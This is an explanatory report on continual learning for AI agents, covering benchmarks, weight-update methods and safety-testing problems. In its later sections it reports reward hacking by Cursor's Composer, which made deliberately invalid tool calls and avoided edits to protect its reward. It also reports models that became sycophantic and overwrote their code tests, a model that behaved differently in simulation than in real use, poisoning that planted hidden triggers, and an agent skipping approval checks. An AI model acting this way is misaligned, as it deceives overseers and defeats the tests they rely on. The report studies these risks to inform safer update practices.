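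The online leaderboard gives slightly different figures. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI, which helped build the test, listed a gain of 24.1% on its *Continual Learning Bench* page for both Sonnet with full context and Claude Code running the same model. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had a larger gain than full context (22.4% versus 18.9%), though full context still had the higher score. The gain for GPT-5.4 with a notepad had doubled to 15.6%. Full context is therefore a strong and fairly cheap baseline, but the data don't show that it beats a good memory system.

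The leaderboard also still had the same 12 systems as the paper, the newest being Claude Opus 4.7 from April. Snorkel AI lists results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other benchmarks, but not on this one. The results are therefore for models from spring 2026, and models improved greatly over the rest of the year.

The paper abbreviates the benchmark's name to CL-BENCH, which is easy to confuse with CL-bench, a different benchmark that Epoch AI also tracks. CL-bench tests whether a model can apply new knowledge from a text, and a model can do well on it without improving from one task to the next.

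### When the database changes

The database task resembles a new employee's first weeks working with a company's records. The agent answers 40 questions about product reviews by writing queries in SQL, a standard database language. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores higher if the agent used fewer queries to reach it, and a wrong answer scores zero.

Nobody tells the agent how the database is organised. The table of electronics reviews is called "g2_reviews", the column "vrf" shows whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers these facts can count the verified electronics purchases with a single query. After a reset, it needs two or three more queries to rediscover them.

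After question 20, the team changes the database. The electronics table gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays. An agent that remembers the old column can still query it and get a plausible but outdated price, with no error message. Elsewhere, the dates of reviews move into new columns and 30% of the old entries disappear. Some of the agent's knowledge is now wrong, but discarding all of it would be just as bad, since much of the database is unchanged.

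Asawa and colleagues found that models often kept wrong beliefs they had formed early, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. A bookkeeping agent with this fault would keep using a supplier's old payment terms after they changed. A larger memory doesn't help if the agent relies on the wrong entry.

Agents also made the opposite mistake of overreacting to the latest feedback. In one sales forecast, an agent decided it had predicted too many sales of king-size bed frames in New York, so it forecast about 228 a year for the next five years. Its only feedback was a single score for the whole set of forecasts, which fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936. The agent concluded it had now predicted too few, and its next forecast rose from 321 bed frames in the first year to 580 in the fifth. It didn't combine the two rounds of feedback into an estimate in between.

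In the disease task, an agent had relevant findings from earlier studies in its notepad but dismissed them as belonging to "a different study schema". It then submitted the same survival estimates for 28 of the 36 groups of patients and scored almost nothing.

Performance on the first problem after each change in conditions showed how much of an agent's improvement carried over. GPT-5.4 with full context carried over almost none, although its earlier experience was still in the context window. Most of its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

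### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, an agent practises a board game before playing the scored games. The player explores a wilderness by playing cards, and must manage fatigue and plan routes. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it, and because people need dozens of games to master it.

The agent plays the first five in-game days of a campaign ten times, each of which would take an experienced person two to four hours. It can achieve up to 21 objectives but has to discover what they are. The first eight games are for practice, and the agent's score is the better of its last two. For most models, the software compacts the context whenever it reaches 250,000 tokens, which happens several times in a game. The agent can write notes, which are its only dependable way to keep specific information.

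To measure learning, Epoch AI also gives each model a separate run of only two games and tells it to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is the best result from the last two games of the ten-game run minus the best result from the two-game run. Both results are the best of two games, so the ten-game run doesn't get an advantage from having more chances at a lucky score.

When the test launched in July 2026, models' scores stayed roughly flat over repeated games and well below those of human experts. Their learning scores were zero or negative. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other frontier models gained two to three. This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that frozen models can improve through practice and notes, because the comparison controls for each model's starting ability.

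The size of the improvement is hard to judge. If Opus 5.5 started at 8 objectives, five more would be 38% of the available gain, but if it started at 14, they would be 71%. The five-objective gain also comes from a single setting. Epoch AI has reduced its larger experiments from ten runs to five, and since September it has analysed the learning experiments internally and no longer publishes charts of them.

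The results also depend on technical choices that have little to do with learning. Compacting the context at 250,000 tokens instead of near the full window raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. These changes equal two and a half to three objectives, about as much as most frontier models gained from practice. Some of this effect should cancel out if both runs use the same setting, but a gain of two objectives still needs more evidence than a gain of five.

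#### The human players

Epoch AI recruited 15 people from the personal and professional networks of the test's creators, and two dropped out. The others played through a text interface with nearly the same information as the agents, for up to 60 hours at $30 an hour. They earned a 25% bonus if they reached 10 objectives, a level Epoch AI labelled "better than AI", and a 50% bonus if they reached 15. The best human score so far is 21 out of 21.

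The human players are useful for comparing final scores but less so for comparing learning. A person can play the game for the first time only once, so Epoch AI compared each person's scored games with their first two. People knew that these early games didn't count and may have used them to explore, which would make their improvement look larger. Epoch AI saw no sign that anyone had played them without trying, and expects that beginners would have scored low anyway. Even so, a learning score of five for a person wouldn't mean the same as a five for an agent.

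#### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

After GPT-6 Astra came out in September, frontier models began to beat the median human on average and occasionally matched the best. Astra's scores jumped because it found that one card let it bypass much of the game, including the need to manage fatigue and travel efficiently. Earlier models had played the card without discovering everything it could do. The best human player in the comparison had used it too.

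The jump doesn't show whether Astra learned the trick through practice. Astra may have worked it out during the eight practice games, or it may have seen the card's potential as soon as it read the rules, which would reflect starting ability. The learning score could distinguish the two, but Epoch AI doesn't give one for Astra.

Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than whether a model can find "one weird trick". It then checked several other leading models, found that the ban had no significant effect on their scores, and made the game without the card the standard version. The ban makes sense for a test of broad skill, but the test no longer measures whether a model gets better by finding shortcuts, as experienced workers often do. Epoch AI still plans to run new models with the card as a separate experiment.

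#### What the auditors criticised

Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit its benchmarks, reviewed the first version of the test in July. It praised the game but concluded that as a test of continual learning it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the setup may have kept agents from showing what they could learn. The auditors found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. They suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction, and giving them many more games.

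Epoch AI rejected most of these suggestions. It considers organising notes without a reminder to be part of the ability it wants to measure, and it wants to test models as customers would use them. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. Epoch AI's results are relevant to an employer who installs an agent without special preparation. They are weaker evidence on whether written notes could ever be enough, because better instructions might produce much better notes.

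Epoch AI tried 18 games instead of 10 but stopped in September because the extra games made little difference. That result comes mostly from a period when models learned little or nothing from 10 games, so it doesn't show where newer models such as Opus 5.5 would level off.

### Learning the rules within one session

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over a much shorter time. It consists of small interactive environments without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Asawa and colleagues say it measures how well a system acquires a skill within one environment. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made it, reports that people can solve all the environments.

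The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's later reports, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All three models were frozen, so any learning took place in context.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day, using a setup with features that OpenAI designed for managing the context. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, so it is the right figure for comparing Astra with Opus 5. The 37-point difference came from different software around the same model. This supports the trained-once route, because better handling of the context can greatly improve performance without any change to the weights.

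The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is harder to interpret as learning. An agent must discover something about an unfamiliar environment to solve it, so newer models are probably better at learning within a session. But they may also start with better guesses about how such games work, or plan better once they know the rules. The published scores don't separate these explanations, because there is no comparison run in which the agent lacks its earlier experience. They also don't show whether an agent would do better if it returned to a similar environment a week later.

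### When experience gets in the way

An agent that works for months will accumulate both useful and irrelevant experience. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents handle this mix by controlling how much the tasks in a series have in common. In some series, later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier ones, while in others earlier work isn't guaranteed to help. An agent with a good memory should improve in the first kind of series without letting irrelevant experience harm its performance in the second. The paper also introduces MemProbe, a memory that stores past interactions, insights and skills but filters out experience that seems unreliable.

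*No Reset*, a paper by Romain Froger and colleagues, tests agents that are never reset. It turns two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into long sessions in which conversations, files and earlier mistakes accumulate. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable in these sessions, according to a news report on the paper, *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026). The report gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear.

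Agents that decline in this way may still be able to learn. Asawa's objection to stringing together competition questions may apply here too. If the tasks in a session have little in common, earlier work fills up the context but offers few useful lessons. Still, the decline shows that a high score on separate tasks doesn't reliably predict how an agent will behave after a week on the job.

Froger and colleagues improved reliability by changing the training. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for one task at a time, but they trained theirs on long series of tasks, which exposed it to the effects of its earlier actions on later ones. Voss reports that the improvement carried over to new kinds of tasks without further training. If this holds up, developers could train models to handle long jobs before release and then freeze them.

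#### Notes that don't help

The bigger problem may be how agents choose what to write down. The blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes *Continual-ARC*, an experiment that gave agents small grid puzzles and brought them back later with new inputs. Because the inputs changed, agents could save a lot of work by storing the method for solving a puzzle, but its old answer was useless. Each wrong answer or request for a demonstration used up part of a budget.

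When three agent systems chose which notes to keep, they saved almost none of their budget. One of them loaded its stored skills almost every one of the 175 times a puzzle returned, but the skills contained only general advice. When the researchers told the systems to keep one runnable program for each puzzle, they saved between 17% and 62% of the budget that learning could have saved. The models could evidently use good notes, but they didn't write them without being told what to keep. However, the researchers knew that the puzzles would return, while an employee often has to guess what will be useful later.

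Other results are mixed. *ContinualSkillBench* found that working through 100 related subtasks in order generally improved performance, but the gains varied widely by model and field. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), five agents worked on a series of machine learning problems, either keeping their earlier work or starting afresh. All five reached their final results faster on average when they kept their earlier work. The quality of those results varied widely, and the agents sometimes applied old lessons too broadly.

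Many of these tests also can't show whether an improvement came from the agent's notes or from earlier text still in its context. *PAST-Bench* (2026) clears the context between sessions, so any improvement must come from saved notes, skills or rules. This is closer to how agents usually work than one continuous conversation.

### From ten games to six months

All of these tests are short compared with the time people take to master a job. Ten games of Earthborne Rangers would take an experienced player 20 to 40 hours, or about a working week. Each series in Continual Learning Bench has at most 120 problems, which Asawa thinks may be too few to expose the limits of keeping everything in context. That method may have done well partly because the tests ended before the context filled up, which would happen within weeks in the bookkeeping job.

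Newer projects test agents over longer periods or on more realistic work. *SCLATE* (2026) runs agents such as Claude Code and Codex through simulated days and weeks of work with different memory systems. One run covers 30 working days, about a quarter of the bookkeeper's six months. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers 89 professional roles and has more than 16,000 human-written grading criteria, but each series contains only five assignments.

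These tests differ from a job in more than length. Nearly all of them need a score that a program can calculate, so they leave out work whose results are slow or ambiguous, such as keeping a difficult client. They also involve few people, whereas an accountant learns much of what she knows from colleagues and customers. Asawa doubts that current models can imitate users well enough to test whether an agent is learning what one person wants. An experienced bookkeeper's ability to sense that a set of accounts looks wrong would be harder still to test, since somebody would first have to create accounts with the kind of irregularities that prompt such a hunch.

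Continual Learning Bench has no human scores yet, though Snorkel AI says it is collecting some. Without them, it is unclear whether capturing a quarter of the available gain is far below what a person would manage. The benchmark also accepts systems that change their weights, and Asawa favours designing models to learn that way from the start, but his team has so far tested only learning through context and notes.

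## Updating a model after release: methods, obstacles and safety testing

A developer can keep training a model after release with the same software it used before, and at least one company ships new weights several times a day. Most developers still freeze their models' weights. The oldest reason is that a network trained on new data can lose much of what it learned before.

### Why new training damages old skills

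A network keeps all its skills in the same weights, so a change that improves one skill can spoil another. Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the error on a task the network has already learned. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradients for the old and new tasks, meaning the directions in which changing the weights raises each error fastest. A training step on the new task moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation, this changes the error on the old task by

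$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

If the gradients for the old and new tasks point in similar directions, a training step on the new task helps both. If they are at right angles, performance on the old task stays the same, and if they point in opposite directions, it gets worse. Training on both tasks at once balances the harm against the benefit. Once the old examples are gone, nothing corrects changes that harm the old task, and thousands of steps in a row can wipe out the old skill, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

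Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, sort the older remedies into three schools. One penalises changes to weights that matter for old tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, trains on

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \, (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Other methods add new units for each task and freeze the old ones, or store old examples and mix them into later training. Each has a price. The penalty leaves less room for new learning, and the growing network takes more memory. Mixing in old examples requires having them, and a firm that downloads an open model usually doesn't have its training data.

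A network can also lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) by training a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. An agent with this problem would learn more slowly in its third year at a firm than in its first.

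### Why Lampinen thinks forgetting is no longer the main problem

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), Andrew Lampinen argued that scale and pre-training have greatly reduced both problems. His best evidence is that developers already train language models in stages, from pre-training to reinforcement learning, that use very different data. If each stage badly damaged the results of the one before, the process wouldn't work.

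Earlier research mostly used small networks, sometimes only a few layers deep. Wider networks forget less, partly because their gradients for different tasks are closer to perpendicular, which brings the product in the first formula closer to zero. This is plausible because two random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 3% for a thousand dimensions and 0.1% for a million. Real gradients aren't random, so this is only an illustration. Pre-trained networks also forget less than networks trained from scratch, and the benefit grows with size.

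Some forgotten skills can also be recovered fairly easily. Lampinen cites findings that the inner layers often still hold the information for an old task after performance has dropped, so retraining the output layers restores the skill. To counter loss of plasticity, he points to common techniques such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. He also says some researchers attribute the problem to the abrupt switches between tasks in the experiments.

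The argument from the training process is convincing for the few stages that specialists plan, mix and test, but an agent that updates every night would go through hundreds of stages a year with much less supervision. A skill that retraining could recover is also no use to a client whose invoices are wrong today. Lampinen himself says only that the problems have become smaller.

He thinks language models are weakest at building new learning on old. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and that concept may deepen her understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they don't learn an entirely new field as efficiently as that experience should allow. They often learn a new task well from context, but nobody has a general method for applying what they learn beyond that context.

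### Training a model to act as if it had the manual

The most direct attempt at such a recipe is context distillation. Suppose the bookkeeping firm has a manual. A model writes questions that the manual helps to answer, such as how to book a freight invoice, and the original model answers them with the manual in its context window. A copy then gets only the questions, and the training software adjusts its weights until its probabilities for each token match the original's. With $c$ for the manual, $x$ for a question and $y$ for an answer, training looks for new weights $\theta_c$ that minimise

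$$\mathbb{E}_x \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c) \;\|\; p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same.

Distilling a text into a model's weights needs no grader, because the training signal comes from the model's own answers. The teacher is the same model with the text in context, so distillation can make a lesson last but can't directly teach the model something it didn't understand when reading. If Steven Byrnes is right that a frozen model can't make sense of a linear algebra textbook, distilling the whole book at once would only preserve the model's misunderstanding. A developer might get around this by distilling the chapter on matrices first and then having the updated model read about eigenvectors. That would be a good test of whether weight updates can do something that notes can't.

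Distillation is also slow. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) tried it on a model with 2 billion weights, using short passages from SQuAD, a reading test. With 100 generated questions per passage, distillation took more than ten minutes and reached 65% of the score that the model got with the passage in view. When they trained the model on the test question itself, distillation took nine seconds and reached 98.8%. So the weights could hold the information, and the hard part was preparing the model for questions not known in advance.

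### Generating add-on weights from a document

Distillation doesn't have to change the whole model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the add-on method that Transformer describes, leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \alpha B A$$

The rank is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. If $W$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank is 8, the add-on has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. A developer can train the add-on with any signal, including distillation, and remove it later.

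Charakorn and colleagues at Sakana AI use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, to avoid training separately on each document. The frozen model reads the document, and the hypernetwork uses the intermediate results at each layer to produce $A$ and $B$ for that layer in one pass. The team trained the hypernetwork on many documents so that the model with the add-on would answer as it does when given the document. For a long document, the software makes an add-on for each chunk and joins them into one of higher rank.

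The table gives results for 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from long texts. Scores are relative to the same model's score with the text in its context window.

| Method | Relative score | Time per text | Extra memory during the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the actual question | 90.1% | 40 seconds | 7.8 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 85.7% | 0.2 seconds | 11.5 GB |
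| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 465 seconds | 59.9 GB |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 70.4% | 73 seconds | 79.4 GB |

The hypernetwork takes a few tenths of a second, which is fast enough to turn a supervisor's correction into weights before the agent processes its next invoice. But the model is small, and the tests mostly measure whether it can recall facts from a text. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that the hypernetwork generates weights as if every later question will concern the document, which would be a problem for an agent that has other tasks.

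*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights and is 20 times larger than any earlier target. Devine, Ryan and colleagues work for Interval, a company that hopes to use the technology commercially. They measured how often the model correctly predicted the next token of a document it had never seen, given the correct text up to that point. For documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the add-on raised accuracy from 63.4% to 84.9%. At 8,192 tokens, the gain shrank to between 0.3 and 3.1 percentage points. At 16,384, accuracy fell to under 26%, far worse than without the add-on.

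The collapse probably occurred because training used texts of at most 4,096 tokens, and training on longer texts may fix it. Six months of bookkeeping at 100,000 tokens a day would fill about 3,000 documents of that maximum length. The test also shows only that the model can reproduce a text, not that it can act on it, as an agent must. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) tested question answering. Its generator, CLIK, beat earlier ones but did worse than a model with the full text in its context.

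Storing skills in a model's weights may already work better than supplying them as text. Devine and colleagues cite LatentSkill, a 2026 system that converts agents' skill files into add-on weights for a model with 8 billion weights. The model did better with the add-on weights than with the files in its context window. This is some of the most direct support for weight updates, because both versions start from the same skill files.

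An add-on generated from text is also easy to correct, because the text remains the master copy. Devine and colleagues propose that a slower, stronger model review an agent's mistakes during quiet periods, add the lessons to the text and generate the add-on again. They haven't tested this. Such an agent would learn only what somebody can write down, so it wouldn't acquire the bookkeeper's hunch that nobody can put into words.

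### Changing few weights, or changing them at different speeds

Another way to limit forgetting is to change only a small part of the network. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues used a model with a memory layer, a very large table of trainable slots from which each token looks up only a few. When the model trains on new facts with standard next-token prediction, the software updates only the slots that these facts use much more than ordinary text does.

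The team taught a model with 1.3 billion weights new facts in three ways and then retested it on general knowledge questions. Training all the weights lowered its score by 89%, LoRA by 71%, and sparse updates by 11%, although the model learned the new facts equally well each time. LoRA's add-on weights can interfere with everything else while they are on, although people often assume that they protect old knowledge. They do protect it if the software can switch them off. The model was small, so Lampinen would expect less damage in a large one. The sparse method also needs a model with a memory layer, so developers can't simply apply it to most existing models.

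In Nested Learning, an approach from Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, different parts of a network learn at different speeds. An ordinary language model has two speeds, since its context changes with every token and its weights never change after release. Hope, an architecture based on Nested Learning, adds a chain of blocks that update at intermediate speeds. Each block accumulates the learning signal over a fixed length of text and then updates its weights. Blocks that update after short stretches adapt quickly, while those that update after long stretches preserve older knowledge. The signal comes from the text the model is reading, so it requires no human grading.

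Hope retained what it had learned of Manchu while learning Kalamang. This is encouraging, but the models in the original work had at most 1.3 billion weights, and it is unclear whether frontier-scale models would also benefit. Lampinen gives a reason to think they might. He considers the sharp boundary between context and weights artificial, because connections in the brain change on every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime.

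### What Cursor learns from its users

Cursor's products show that frequent weight updates can work commercially. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trained Tab, its model for suggesting a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and programmers give feedback each time they accept or reject a suggestion.

Their simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer will accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

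$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the size of the edit and of later suggestions.

The training method needs feedback on the current version of the model, because feedback on an older version is of little use for predicting what the current one would do. The company therefore releases an updated version, collects reactions to it and trains again. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. The model had learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but different from learning to write better code.

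In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a new version of Composer, Cursor's coding agent, every five hours. In each cycle, they collect billions of tokens from user interactions, convert users' reactions into rewards, adjust all the model's weights and run tests before release. They train on real interactions because their simulated coding environments imitate a computer well but a human user badly.

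The company compared the updated Composer 1.5 with the earlier version on live users. The updated agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Because both versions worked for users during the same period, the comparison comes close to measuring a learning gain on real work, though a modest one. The updates also go to every user at once, which Khurram Javed complains about in his and Sutton's interview with Sequoia Capital. He wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns.

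Composer also found ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The team had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

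They argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users complain. This applies only to tricks that users can see. A bookkeeping agent that learned to hide doubtful entries in a miscellaneous account might please its supervisor until auditors found them.

### What Engram and Oak Lab promise

Two new companies want to go further than Cursor. One is Engram, founded to train a separate model for every team. Its founders are Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, who was first author on the sparse-updates work. Engram trains add-on weights on a team's documents, conversations and feedback, aiming to produce a model that knows a company as a long-standing employee does. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders say they are working with Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey.

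Biderman claims that this can cut token use by a factor of 100, because the model no longer has to search for and reread the same files. He says it can answer some questions in 100 tokens where the best frontier models use 100,000. These are company claims with no published test to support them. Biderman's interview figure of 80 GB for the key-value cache of a single Wikipedia article, on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, is clearly too high. The cache takes a third of a megabyte per token, so an article of 40 kilobytes, or about 10,000 tokens, needs only 3.3 GB.

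The founders' better argument is that an agent with notes has to search them, and it can't search for something it doesn't know is there. Lin gives the example of a model that hears about a colleague's research and recalls a related project nobody asked about. She thinks such associations can only happen in the model's weights. That claim is too strong, since software can retrieve related notes automatically, but somebody still has to decide in advance what counts as related.

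Oak Lab, Sutton and Javed's company, wants to replace the learning algorithm. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and described a two-part cure to Sequoia Capital. The first part gives every weight its own step size, which the network also learns. Most weights would barely change with each new example, so the knowledge in them would survive. The second part is continual backpropagation, which keeps adding a few new units with random weights while the network trains. Ordinary training sets random weights only at the start, and Sutton thinks networks stop learning when they have used up that initial variety.

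Continual backpropagation has worked in published experiments on networks far smaller than language models. The rest of Oak Lab's proposal is a plan for the next couple of years. Javed says developers couldn't apply these algorithms to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch, because the network must learn how to learn from the beginning. Oak Lab's proposal would therefore cost much more upfront than Engram's, which works with any transformer whose weights the company can access.

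### Obstacles to live updates

#### Serving a thousand sets of weights

A GPU reads a model's weights from memory and uses them for many customers' requests at the same time. If each of a thousand firms had its own full version of Llama 3 70B, the weights would take up 140 TB, and most of the chips would sit idle much of the day. Giving each firm a small set of add-on weights for a shared base model largely solves this. A rank-16 add-on to the three matrices in the feed-forward part of each layer has about 142 million weights, or 283 MB. A thousand of them take up 283 GB, about twice as much as the base model.

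The memory saved depends on how much text an add-on of a given rank can store. The Internalizer needs rank 144 for 4,096 tokens. On Llama 3 70B, an add-on of that rank would take about 2.5 GB, more than the 1.3 GB key-value cache it would replace, though the Internalizer attaches its add-ons to a smaller part of its own target model than this estimate assumes. Doc-to-LoRA's lower-memory settings would need about 50 MB for 8,000 tokens, compared with 2.6 GB of cache, but nobody has shown that they work on a model of this size.

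Add-ons also accumulate as an agent learns. *Latent Merger* (2026) combines several generated add-ons into one with a limited rank. It cites an earlier method, KMerge, which keeps a fixed number of add-ons and merges similar ones when space runs out. Merging brings back the risk of interference that separate add-ons were meant to avoid. Another reason for Lampinen's optimism is that the model size needed for a given level of performance keeps falling, which should make frequent and personal updates more affordable.

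#### Private data

A model has to train on a firm's records to build what it learns from that firm's work into its weights. If other customers share those weights, they could benefit from the firm's private information and might even extract some of it. Using a separate add-on for each customer avoids most of this risk. It also suits cases where customers want opposite things, as with the two firms that book freight differently.

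Information is harder to delete from a model's weights than from notes. If a client asks the bookkeeping firm to erase his records, someone can delete his file, but no single weight contains his address. The firm could discard its add-on and train a new one without his data, but retraining a shared model this way would be very expensive.

Even a single user may want barriers between parts of her life. Lin says in the interview with Sequoia Capital that she doesn't want ChatGPT's memory to mix her work and personal conversations. Biderman would like people who change jobs to be able to take the skills their models have learned without taking the employer's secrets. Human employees manage this with confidentiality agreements and judgment, but there is no obvious way to separate skills from secrets in a model's weights.

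#### Feedback from people with other motives

Users can also teach a model bad habits on purpose. An employee who pads his expenses has an incentive to give the agent good feedback when it approves a claim and bad feedback when it asks for a receipt. Feedback from thousands of honest users would outweigh his in a shared model, but in a model for a firm with 20 employees, he might supply 5% of all feedback and perhaps nearly all the feedback on expenses.

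Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the documents were part of pre-training, so the result doesn't transfer directly to user feedback. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on honest data to dilute malicious data. Limiting how much any one account can influence an update would help, as would checking a sample of the feedback by hand.

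#### Deciding what went well

Programmers give Cursor unusually good feedback. They accept or reject an edit within seconds, and later either keep the code or remove it. A bookkeeper's supervisor mostly says nothing, which may mean that the entry was right or that she hasn't looked. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on coding agents to become less frequent too as the agents take on longer tasks, but each piece should be more informative because it will concern a complete result.

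Getting enough data is a bigger problem for a small firm. Feedback from users is so noisy that Cursor needs billions of tokens for each update. Twenty bookkeeping agents that each generate 100,000 tokens a day would take 500 working days, or about two years, to produce one billion. Cursor's method therefore can't teach a model the habits of a single small firm, though Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Distillation needs much less data because it gives the model a target for every token, but somebody first has to identify the lesson and put it into the context.

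Engram's founders admit that they haven't solved the selection problem either. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Biderman says nobody knows what a model should keep in its weights and what it should look up. A person should remember the code to their front door but has no reason to memorise last year's hotel room number. Biderman would rather have the model work this out than filter the data with hand-written rules.

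### Whether safety tests still apply after an update

Before release, developers test whether a model helps with dangerous requests, deceives its users or oversteps its instructions. The results apply to the specific weights they tested. AI researcher Stephanie Chan points out in her 2025 talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single, static base model.

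Chan relates the problem to catastrophic forgetting. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, and later updates can damage that skill like any other. The developer might not notice, because users who only want the agent to file invoices will never ask it for anything dangerous.

She also draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared a person's beliefs to a web in which a change in one place can force changes elsewhere. Suppose an update teaches the bookkeeping agent that the finance director has approved every payment to a certain supplier for three years. This is true and harmless, but the agent may conclude that it no longer needs to ask for her approval.

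In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that described Claude as a system that games its rewards, without giving examples of how to do it. The models became more sycophantic and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests for their code. Documents that claimed the opposite had no such effect. Ordinary post-training afterwards removed the worst behaviour, but an agent that updates on the job might resume work immediately after learning a new fact, without further post-training.

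Live reinforcement learning can also reward bad behaviour that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests. Composer's deliberately broken tool calls are a mild example. Further tests may not reveal such behaviour. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulation. If all the new training happens in real use, a model might change its behaviour there but behave as before in tests.

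#### Testing every update

A developer can test each update before releasing it, keep a record of it and reverse it if something goes wrong. Cursor already does part of this. It releases a new version of Composer only if that version shows no significant decline on the company's tests. The weights then stay fixed for a few hours, until the next version replaces it. Jackson and colleagues describe these as quality tests and don't mention any safety tests.

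Safety tests take more work because the worst failures are rare. If a model passes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Ruling out a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 trials. A developer that updates its model every five hours, or about 34 times a week, would need about a million trials a week for each kind of failure. A large company could afford this for one shared model but hardly for a thousand separate ones.

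Small declines can also add up. If a test allows each version to score half a point lower than the one before, 34 successive versions could lose a total of 17 points in a week without any of them failing. Comparing every version with the original release prevents this. A developer could run a short set of safety tests on every update and the full set once a week, or whenever the weights have moved a certain distance from those of the last version that passed. A rare new fault could still go unnoticed for up to a week, so it would make sense to restrict what the agent may do without approval between full tests.

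A developer can easily reverse an update if it has kept the earlier weights. This is even easier if the update is an add-on, because the software can detach it to restore the tested base model. If the developer has also logged the data behind each update, it can find the update that caused the problem and retrain without it, so the agent keeps the rest of what it has learned. Neither method recovers payments the agent has already sent or removes notes the faulty version wrote, which the restored version will still read.

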